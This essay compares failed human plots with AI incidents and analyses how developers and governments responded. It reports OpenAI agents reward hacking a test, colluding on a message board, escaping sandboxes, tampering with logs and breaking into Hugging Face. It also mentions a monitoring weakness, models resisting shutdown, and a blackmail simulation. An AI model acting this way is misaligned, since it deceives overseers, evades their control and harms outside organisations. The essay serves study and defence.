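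A purge also has to reach the people who would try next. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the fighting of 29 August the most serious challenge to General Abdourahamane Tiani since he took power in 2023. According to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, the rebels were young soldiers who had been fighting jihadists at the front and resented the presidential guard's better equipment and safer postings. Two weeks after the fighting, Tiani replaced his chief of staff. The article argues that reshuffling the high command does nothing for soldiers who lack ammunition and reinforcements. If that is right, Tiani has guarded against a plot by generals but has not addressed the cause of the August attempt.

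### How often do assassins succeed?

"Hit or Miss?", a 2009 paper by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The leader died in 59 of them, or 20%. When the attacker fired a weapon or set off a bomb, the leader died about one time in four.

Countries where somebody tries to kill the leader differ from other countries in many ways, so Jones and Olken studied the effects of assassination by comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. The two groups should otherwise be similar, because whether a shot hits is largely luck. They found that autocracies were more likely to move towards democracy after a successful assassination than after a failed one.

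The design works because it treats each attempt separately, and the study gives no rate at which failed assassins, their groups or other people tried again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, a ruler would survive six attempts about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), so Alexander II needn't have been extraordinarily lucky to escape as often as he did. The true chance per attempt is probably lower than 20%, because many failures go unreported. Marshall and Marshall note that there are a great many reports of attempts and plots against rulers, but they compiled only the successful assassinations.

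### Do terrorists try again?

The figures on failed and foiled terrorist plots don't show whether the plotters tried again. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson compiled START's data on jihadist plots in the United States, which record how each plot developed and ended but not what the plotters did next. Dahl's own longer list doesn't record this either.

Many foiled plotters go to prison, so the closest evidence on how often individuals try again comes from studies of released prisoners. Andrew Silke and John Morrison reported in 2020 that between 2013 and 2019 England and Wales released 196 people convicted of terrorism-related offences, six of whom (3%) were convicted of another terrorism offence. Thomas Renard found a rate below 5% among jihadists convicted in Belgium.

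These reconviction figures are reassuring, but they leave out attackers who die before a court can convict them again. Usman Khan went to prison in 2012 over a terrorist plot, came out on licence in 2018 and killed two people near London Bridge the next year before police shot him dead. Many of the 196 had also been free for only a few years, and the authorities supervised them. The prisoners officials consider most dangerous tend to stay in prison longest. The original offences include raising money and sharing propaganda, so a large part of the group had never attempted an attack.

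The definition of reoffending also makes a big difference. American intelligence agencies count about 17% of former Guantánamo detainees as confirmed to have returned to terrorist or insurgent activity. This test is broader than a court conviction, and most of these men had never stood trial before their release.

None of these sources gives a rate for movements, and there is no good figure for how likely a group is to attack again after its first attack fails. Clauset and Gleditsch counted how many terrorist groups kept attacking, but they did not separate groups whose first attack failed from those whose first attack succeeded.

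| Who or what is attempted again | Closest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, coups | 3–5 of 112 African failures led to a success by the same leader within five years | Many leaders are unnamed |
| Same person, terrorism | 3% of prisoners released in England and Wales were convicted of terrorism again | Leaves out attackers who died, and includes people who never attempted an attack |
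| Same movement | None | |
| Same target, coups | 54% of African failures led to another attempt in the same country within five years, and 26% to a success | The attempts may have nothing to do with each other |

### What can these rates say about a new kind of attacker?

A defender facing an attacker with no history, such as a misaligned AI system, could use these figures as a starting point, but would first have to decide which human attackers the new one most resembles, and the data don't show which comparison is right. Coups would give a starting success rate of 40–54% per attempt, and assassinations 20%. The rate at which individuals try again after prison is lower still, but it depends on the state being able to lock people up and watch them afterwards.

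In the coup figures, an attempt that followed a failure was almost as likely to succeed as any other, so the earlier failure was a poor reason to expect the next attempt to fail. This probably holds for other attackers too, wherever the weakness that invited the first attempt remains.

The new attacker's own record can replace these borrowed rates, but only slowly. If its chance of success stays the same each time, and it has failed n times in a row, the highest chance that is still reasonably compatible with that record (at the usual 5% level) is

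p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of success per attempt is 45%, so five failures rule out very little. The limit falls to 21% after 13 failures, the number in Venezuela, and to 3% after 100. But if the attacker gets more capable between attempts, early failures are weak evidence about later attempts, and even 100 of them may not justify much confidence.

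The five-year window suits army officers, who need months or years to find allies, but it would be meaningless for an attacker that can try again in an hour.

A low rate is also reassuring only if there are few failures. If 1% of failures lead to a catastrophe, ten failures have about a 10% chance of leading to at least one. The historian's 500 failures led to five catastrophes.

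## How did developers and governments respond to the AI break-ins of 2026?

AI agents at OpenAI tried again within days rather than years. In May 2026 some of them began looking for ways out of the closed environments in which the company trains and tests its models. In late June others took control of an internal system. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and resumed its tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet by another route the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

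Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into outside organisations. More incidents followed in the autumn. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Anthropic's models tried to access government sites in October, and that one sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. It is disputed whether these incidents count as attempts in the way that human plots do, since OpenAI's agents, for example, were trying to do well in a test and not to harm anyone.

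The Hugging Face case is the best documented because OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August and outside investigators published their own findings the same day. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking competent, although its account includes several unflattering details.

The Hugging Face break-in is better described as a warning shot than as a failed attempt, because the agents got in. Some of the earlier events, in May and June, were closer to failed attempts.

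### What did OpenAI notice before the break-in?

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off its products' safeguards for the test to measure the most the models could do. But agents looked for the answers instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it as intended.

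| Date | What the agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet to finish a task that was otherwise impossible, and failed | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other in a shared system, which became a message board | None reported |
| By 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared system during a test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
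| 4–6 July | Used the system so heavily that it stopped working | Found the takeover, shut the system down and blocked the route |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None, as OpenAI did not yet know |

OpenAI's internal team saw the first signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

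The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that the staff on call knew the agents were taking a hacking test. They may have taken an alert about apparent hacking as a sign that the test was working. Staff no longer had that excuse on 5 July, when they found that agents had taken over a system the company relied on.

The staff took the system offline the same day, had new restrictions in place by 6 July, and told the software's developer about the flaw. This was a good response to faulty software, but it did not deal with the agents that had found the flaw. The staff who investigated the June alert had known about the message board, but OpenAI reports that its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The Japanese police forces that investigated Aum had a similar problem.

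By early July, OpenAI had completed the first two of the five steps by noticing the activity and tracing it to its own agents. It failed at the third because it did not see the activity as part of a continuing threat. Substitution followed very quickly, when agents built a second message board. Those agents had been trained during the weeks when the first board was available, and closing that route did not change what they had learned to do when a task was too hard.

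### Who worked out what had happened?

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports an account that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave at a technology conference in Helsinki. The security team first saw a large number of simultaneous attempts. Some looked clumsy, but the team soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attack because of the way the attempts ran in parallel. The team might have lost time if it had judged the attackers by their worst attempts.

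The team then had trouble studying the attack with commercial AI models, because safety restrictions meant to stop attackers also kept the models from handling hacking methods for defenders. The team had to switch to an open model that it could run and adapt itself.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

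OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face attack partly by accident. On 19 July an alert flagged odd activity in its research systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July.

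| | First sign to recognition by OpenAI | Recognition to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access and message board in May | Some of it seen around 26 May, but not understood | Three months, on 26 August |
| Takeover of the internal system | One day to the first alert, nine to the full discovery | About seven weeks, on 26 August |
| Hugging Face break-in | Nine days from the start | One day |

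Nine days is fast compared with the months the Japanese police took to trace the Matsumoto attack to Aum. But the public learned of the earlier incidents only after a later one had succeeded. If other developers had known about the message board at OpenAI, they could have checked in June whether their own systems had any. A company has little reason to announce an incident that seems to have harmed nobody, so this delay may be typical.

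### How independent was the investigation?

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

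Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) lists the limits that the investigators acknowledged: the volume of records was very large, some activity had not been captured, and they had used other AI agents to help read the records.

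The tampering matters for the first of the five steps because an attacker who edits the logs can hide an attack from a defender who relies on them. OpenAI also found that models had tried to erase or alter their outputs. However, the models openly described these plans in their chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. For now, defenders who read these notes can get the kind of information that the tsar's police could get only from an informer.

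Six days were enough to establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has proposed a fuller investigation, which, according to The Decoder, would examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the training runs that had reinforced the behaviour and assess whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause. This could take weeks or months and require deep access.

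Critics also complained that OpenAI had set restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation. They have a point, because METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, whereas American air crash investigators don't need the airline's. But OpenAI did give them access within weeks, and they published findings that embarrassed it.

### Did the measures fit the next attempt?

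OpenAI responded far more broadly in late July than it had at the start of the month. It blocked ExploitGym, cut off most of the research systems' connections to the internet and removed the shared system that the agents had used. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts the models had created. By 23 July the company had shut down the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had missed.

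Shutting down the derived models mattered because agents could use the work of other agents they had never dealt with. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material left behind by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's response was now comparable to acting against a whole human movement, not only the people who had carried out one attack.

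The plan of action that OpenAI published on 26 August covered containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The August report had warned about this type of weakness, noting that human error often opens gaps and that agents may find them.

OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after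 security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 23 October.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version, so the fix protected nobody for months.

The September incident is mixed evidence on whether the August measures worked. An agent got out again, so the measures had not closed every route. But its access was limited, and OpenAI apparently stopped training the same day. In July, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. That is a real improvement, even if much of it came from faster detection rather than better containment.

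It is harder to judge whether the repairs since then are good enough, because outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's word for the most important points. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The review's findings don't contradict OpenAI's statement, since the company may have repaired the weakness before its own exercise, and "trivially" does not rule out difficult routes.

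OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than the models in the test. ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. That would help customers, but the break-in began inside the company, where those controls were off.

A hundredfold reduction also gives less protection when there are many agents. If about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the July attack, dividing by 100 would leave seven. This is a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured the tendency in a separate test and the agents influenced each other. But even one agent could greatly help the others. On 10 July, a single agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board.

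### Will outsiders be able to check?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. This could help with several of the five steps, since evaluators who work inside a company but don't depend on it for promotion may be quicker to report a bad sign. Nearly four weeks later OpenAI was still finalising the contracts, according to the statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

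By then OpenAI had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. The three say the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

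Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its internal investigation. If the researchers did break the rules, the company had a legitimate reason to act. But either way, OpenAI lost people who knew the July incident well, and the three warned that their former colleagues were now more afraid to speak. Desai's criticism of managers who fire people after a failure applies here even if these managers fired them for a different reason.

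The researchers also asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. OpenAI publicly agreed and said the whole industry needed to commit to this. If developers trained their models in ways that made the working notes less honest or harder to read, the next investigators would have much less evidence.

### What did the American government do?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation in the summer. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC also plans to make senior executives testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI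 safety incidents and consumer harms*.

The FTC can obtain records that METR could only request. But it is mainly investigating whether the companies misled consumers or failed to take reasonable precautions. Those questions concern past conduct, a limitation shared by the New York trials after the 1993 bombing.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack somebody and cause harm. This would give companies a good reason to contain their agents, but it would do less for early warning. The agent that failed to reach the internet on 8 May harmed nobody. If liability began only with harm, a company would have no new reason to investigate such failures, and might prefer not to record that it knew about them.

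President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, which he considers vital to the national interest. He has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Ferguson is a member of the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget considers more interested in American industry's lead than in regulation. Eight states sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's demands became public, but their suit appears to be about ChatGPT's effects on young people, not the break-ins.

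### Which predictions have held up so far?

The longer list of criteria for an AI warning shot, given with the five steps at the start, comes from people who doubt that any event will prompt an adequate response. The Hugging Face break-in meets some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| Likely to occur | Yes |
| Timely | Unknown, as it depends on how soon a more dangerous system appears |
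| Visceral | Hardly, as it injured nobody and interrupted no essential service |
| Sudden | Yes, although other incidents before and after it made it look less like a single event |
| Unexpected | Largely, as OpenAI calls it the first known attack of its kind |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, by the victim within days and then by the developer |
| Turns people against further AI development | Partly |
| A policy response is ready | Partly, as outside evaluation already had advocates |

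Cyberattacks can be hard to attribute, but here the developer had the records and admitted responsibility.

The evidence on public hostility is mixed. KJZZ reports that the attack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings reached lawmakers. It also reports that some executives of leading AI companies have called for slower development. CBS News cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but without a figure from before the break-ins, we can't tell how many of them came to think so because of the break-ins.

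The doubters also predicted that anger about AI hacking would lead to demand for more AI to defend against it, and this has partly come true. OpenAI concludes that organisations need to use more AI for defence, and Hugging Face's founders cite the attack as a reason to support open models. Both conclusions may be right, since Hugging Face did need an AI model to study the attack. But both also suit the companies' interests, and neither would slow AI development.

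Past crises suggest that alarm alone is not enough to produce an international agreement. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, countries concluded two binding conventions within five months. Radioactive fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War accepted. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. Scientists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol until 1987. By then, the ozone hole had been discovered and industry had profitable substitutes for the chemicals that caused it.

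AI has no agency with comparable expertise and standing, and the American president regards the technology as a national asset. A better comparison for the Hugging Face break-in is therefore the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but it frightened the public, and about 140,000 people left their homes. No treaty followed, but within nine months the American nuclear industry had founded an institute to inspect its plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied it.

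If that pattern holds, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies could matter more than it seems to now, because a later and worse incident might lead governments to adopt a system that already works. This depends on the evaluators starting work and on other developers accepting them too. The nuclear institute put pressure on operators by comparing all of them, and a contract between one company and its chosen assessors doesn't allow that comparison.

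There is also some evidence for another prediction, that people will explain the warning signs away. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In the same report, OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem in all of today's leading models and finds that cheating increased during the training runs behind the incident. Cheating can be common even if breaking into another company is rare, but a defender who concentrates on the rare combination may be surprised when the next escape needs only a configuration error, as the one in September did.

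The agent's apparent intent can also make the incident seem smaller. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution. He is probably right, but the agents still broke into a company whose owners had never agreed to take part in a test. In November Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe close to zero, while a co-founder of Google DeepMind called such hacks "early warning shots". One break-in was unlikely to settle this disagreement about the larger danger, even among people who know the same facts.

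There is less evidence so far that people will come to treat such incidents as normal, at least inside OpenAI. In June, agents took over an internal system and staff let the test continue. In September, one model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It reacted more strongly to the smaller incident because of what had happened in between. Research on near misses suggests that this alertness will fade, and a short pause is much easier to accept than abandoning a model that customers are waiting for. There will also be many opportunities to get used to such incidents, since OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

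## How does an AI system that fails differ from a human plotter who fails?

Arresting Andrei Zhelyabov did not stop his comrades from killing the tsar two days later. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in and the models derived from it. No police force could shut down a whole movement that way. But a model can run in thousands of copies, and its developer is usually working on a more capable successor.

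### What can a developer do that the police can't?

A developer can stop a model running on its own computers without having to find or overpower it, whereas the Japanese police spent months preparing to raid Aum. The developer loses this advantage once there are copies elsewhere, because it can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, if they have been published or stolen.

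Developers often have full logs of what an agent did, while the police had to piece together Aum's activities from scattered clues. But the logs help only if somebody reads them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff missed the agents' collusion for weeks.

One company's logs may also show only part of what happened. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection. Finding who was responsible for such an attack could be harder than tracing a human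 attacker through a rental van.

Investigators can also look inside a model. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, contrasts this with the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow and passed his polygraph tests. Nobody could inspect Ames's thoughts, but researchers can pause, copy and question a model, and can now partly translate its internal activity into ordinary language. At Anthropic, these translations suggested that two models suspected a test more often than their outputs showed.

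A developer can put a model back in the situation where it failed and run it again. If it does this 1,000 times and the model never misbehaves, the formula already used for a run of failed attacks gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour per run. The police never get evidence like this about a plotter. But if customers put the model in similar situations a million times, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a rerun, which is doubtful if it recognises a test. Reruns are therefore much weaker evidence about a model that hides what it would do than about one that blunders.

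Retraining has a similar weakness. A developer can change a model directly, whereas prison staff can only try to reform a plotter, but the developer may not know what the retraining has changed. Suppose a model tampers with a log and the developer trains it not to. The model might learn to leave all records alone, to leave that one kind of log alone, or to tamper only when nobody is likely to notice. Graves reports that training on examples of correct behaviour alone barely improved a model's conduct, though teaching the reasons behind it worked much better. Graves also reports that another model considered how to avoid detection while it cheated.

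In the satirical story *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a demon beats his human captives whenever they try to escape. They haven't tried for months, so he sees no danger in giving them superhuman strength, but he can't tell whether they have become obedient or are waiting for a better chance. A developer has more ways to check, but a quiet period after retraining is weak evidence that an AI is safe for the same reason.

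### What makes an AI system harder to stop?

A human bomber can be in only one place, but many copies of one model can work at the same time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that AI agents combine an insider's broad access with an outsider's ability to act on a large scale. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so one repair may stop them all, but they may also all be able to exploit a weakness that one of them finds.

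A more capable attacker may also arrive sooner. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed needed years to find the money and people for a bigger attack than his nephew's, while AI developers routinely build more capable models. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the attackers in the Hugging Face attack already included a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released, alongside the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. A successor may be better behaved as well as more capable, but the defender can't assume that one model's failure shows the limits of the next.

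This gap between models also affects how people interpret a failure. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, some people want to wait for more evidence because the harm AI does now is so much smaller than the harm it might do later. Someone who had seen Yousef's truck bomb could easily picture a bigger one, but it takes a longer argument to get from an agent that cheats on a test to one that threatens a country.

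A developer that withdraws a model also loses the income and work it provides, whereas the New York police earned nothing by letting Yousef go free. In the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, discusses why we shouldn't be confident that seeing an AI try to escape would persuade a company to withdraw it. Human defenders have had mixed motives too, as Franz von Papen did when he lifted the ban on Hitler's stormtroopers. But Papen was choosing a risky ally, while an AI developer depends on its models for its whole business.

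Reports of a failed attempt might also influence later models. Graves describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's explanation was that the model had apparently absorbed stories about AI systems that resist being switched off. If fiction can have this effect, accurate reports of real break-ins might too, although this is an inference and not something Anthropic found. Human attackers also copy what they read, and the tsar's government couldn't stop Russians from hearing about Karakozov's shot. But a developer chooses its model's training data, so it could publish a report for other defenders and try to keep it out of the next model's training.

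### When is it the same attacker trying again?

Renewed attempts by AI systems can also be counted by person, movement or target, once each has an AI equivalent. The comparison below is original to this report.

| Sense of "trying again" | Human example | AI equivalent | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | Yousef goes from New York to the Manila plot | The same running copy, with its memory and task | Stopping that copy |
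| Same movement | Students revive Narodnaya Volya's name in 1887 | Other copies, later versions, and models trained on its output | Withdrawing or correcting the whole line |
| Same target | Different groups attack the World Trade Center | A rival company's model attacks the same website | Repairing the website's defences |

The rows can give very different counts. Suppose 100 copies of a model attack a website on Monday and fail, an updated version tries in June, and another company's model tries in September. Counting by running copy gives no renewed attempts, counting by line of models gives one, and counting by target gives two. Monday's attack could also count as one failure or 100, but the copies are too alike to treat it as 100 independent failures when estimating the model's chances.

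It is also unclear where one line of AI systems ends and another begins. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. Its maker has licensed it to 12 institutions and retrains it overnight for about a month. The paper asks when such a system becomes a new one under the European Union's AI Act. After a failed attempt, a developer might be tempted to treat every update as a new system with a clean record.

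*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes that two AI systems of the same kind are identical only if they do the same job, follow the same operating principles and are equally trustworthy, so a faulty copy is not the same system as one that works well. That rule makes sense for a hospital that has bought a faulty copy, but it could mislead someone investigating an attack, because the other copies may have behaved well only because they never had the same opportunity.

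It can also be useful to treat one model as several agents. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a forum post, gives the example of a model trained in one way to write code and in another to criticise it. If the model can tell the two tasks apart, it may behave like two agents. A failure at one task would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves on the other, even though the weights are identical.

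Arbel and colleagues would draw the boundaries by goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue, and the law has to punish both.

Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that ordered both identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father. Most courts would hesitate to imprison two people for one person's crime. A developer has less reason to hesitate before stopping every copy and related version of an AI system, at least if a pause doesn't wrong the models. It can work out later which ones shared the goal. So the puzzle about identity matters more for punishing an AI system than for stopping one.

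### What replaces arrest, deterrence and amnesty?

The closest equivalent to arresting an AI model is to stop it and take away its access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the American government define in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model from sensitive work. If a model behaved that way, the agency using it would contain it, revoke its permissions and hold a formal review. A developer should also keep the weights and logs so that it can question the model after stopping it, which was impossible with Catesby once the sheriff's men had killed him.

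An AI system that fails is harder to deter than a human plotter who fails. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law puts duties on persons, so telling an AI to obey it makes little sense at present. He wants developers to design agents that refuse to do anything illegal for the people they work for. Such an agent would obey the law without the threat of punishment, but only if the design works, and a failed attempt puts that in doubt.

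Arbel and colleagues argue that punishment could work on AI systems even if they feel nothing, because they adjust their plans to account for losses and obstacles. They propose companies that people would own and AI systems would run. These companies could hold property and lose it in court. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that the threat of losing resources lets the law influence an agent, because an agent needs computing power whatever its goals are.

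This might deter an AI that manages a business for years. It would do little to deter one that only wants a high score on its current test and has no use for money afterward, nor would it deter one that expects to take control of the courts. Human plotters with large aims can be just as hard to deter. Narodnaya Volya, for example, killed the tsar within four months of the authorities hanging two of its members.

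Amnesty gives a human rebel a reason to stop fighting. Anthropic's closest equivalent is a promise to preserve its models' weights after retirement, made partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues object that this offers an AI something only if the weights carry its goals, and does nothing for an agent that is really one conversation with its own memory and task.

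Researchers have a little evidence about what models respond to. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the experimenters told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. But the wording also makes the scenario more like a film about a doomed computer, so the models may have been following a familiar story.

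An AI amnesty may be a developer's commercial decision to retrain a model and return it to customers. Bavaria's premier lifted the ban on the Nazi Party because Hitler promised to behave. A developer can test a retrained model before trusting it, though a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it is being tested.

### Are human precedents a useful guide?

People who compare AI systems with human wrongdoers mostly think of insiders, such as spies and disloyal employees. The plotter closest to an insider is probably Stepan Khalturin, the carpenter who blew up part of the Winter Palace while living in its basement.

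Pistillo and colleagues go furthest, calling the risk from AI models in government "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. They rely on an American definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so they don't have to show that a model has motives. They are right about the harm, since a leaked secret does the same damage whether a person or a model leaked it. But their first remedy, testing each model adversarially in the conditions where it will be used, works only because models differ from human staff. No agency could put a clerk through hundreds of staged opportunities to leak.

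*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the insider analogy "precise". It argues that the most dangerous employees sincerely believe in a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals and pass every check until something unusual happens. It concludes that no test before release can detect such an AI agent. That is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests, and real models may be less consistent.

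Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, also think that experience with human staff can help, because AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness, and outsiders can turn either against their employer. But *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones. It adds that the methods outsiders use to manipulate AI systems differ from those used on people and are less well understood.

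Some writers worry more that comparing AI systems to human plotters hides the differences between them. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* reports that security staff at AI companies often fail to anticipate what insider threats from AI will be like. Expecting human motives may also mislead investigators. Graves accepts that models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, so an investigator can't look for unexplained wealth, as the CIA's investigators did with Ames.

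*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tests the analogy between AI systems and human insiders, which it regards as only partial. It compares one safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, with British guidance on human insiders. The comparison was a useful source of questions because the safety case had left out the possibility that the AI might corrupt employees or help an outsider get in. But the paper also notes that the dangers from scheming may never arise if AI agents have no motivation, and guidance about people can't settle whether they have any.

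History is a better guide to the defenders than to an AI attacker, because the defenders are still human. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) draws on cases where people failed to detect new dangers or to act on them, and both kinds of failure can happen whether or not the danger has a mind. Even people who expect a superintelligent AI to behave quite unlike a clumsy plotter make comparisons with past human responses. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that humanity may respond to an AI warning shot as badly as it responded to COVID-19. History could become a worse guide to the defenders, though, if they leave more of the monitoring to AI systems that share the attacker's blind spots.
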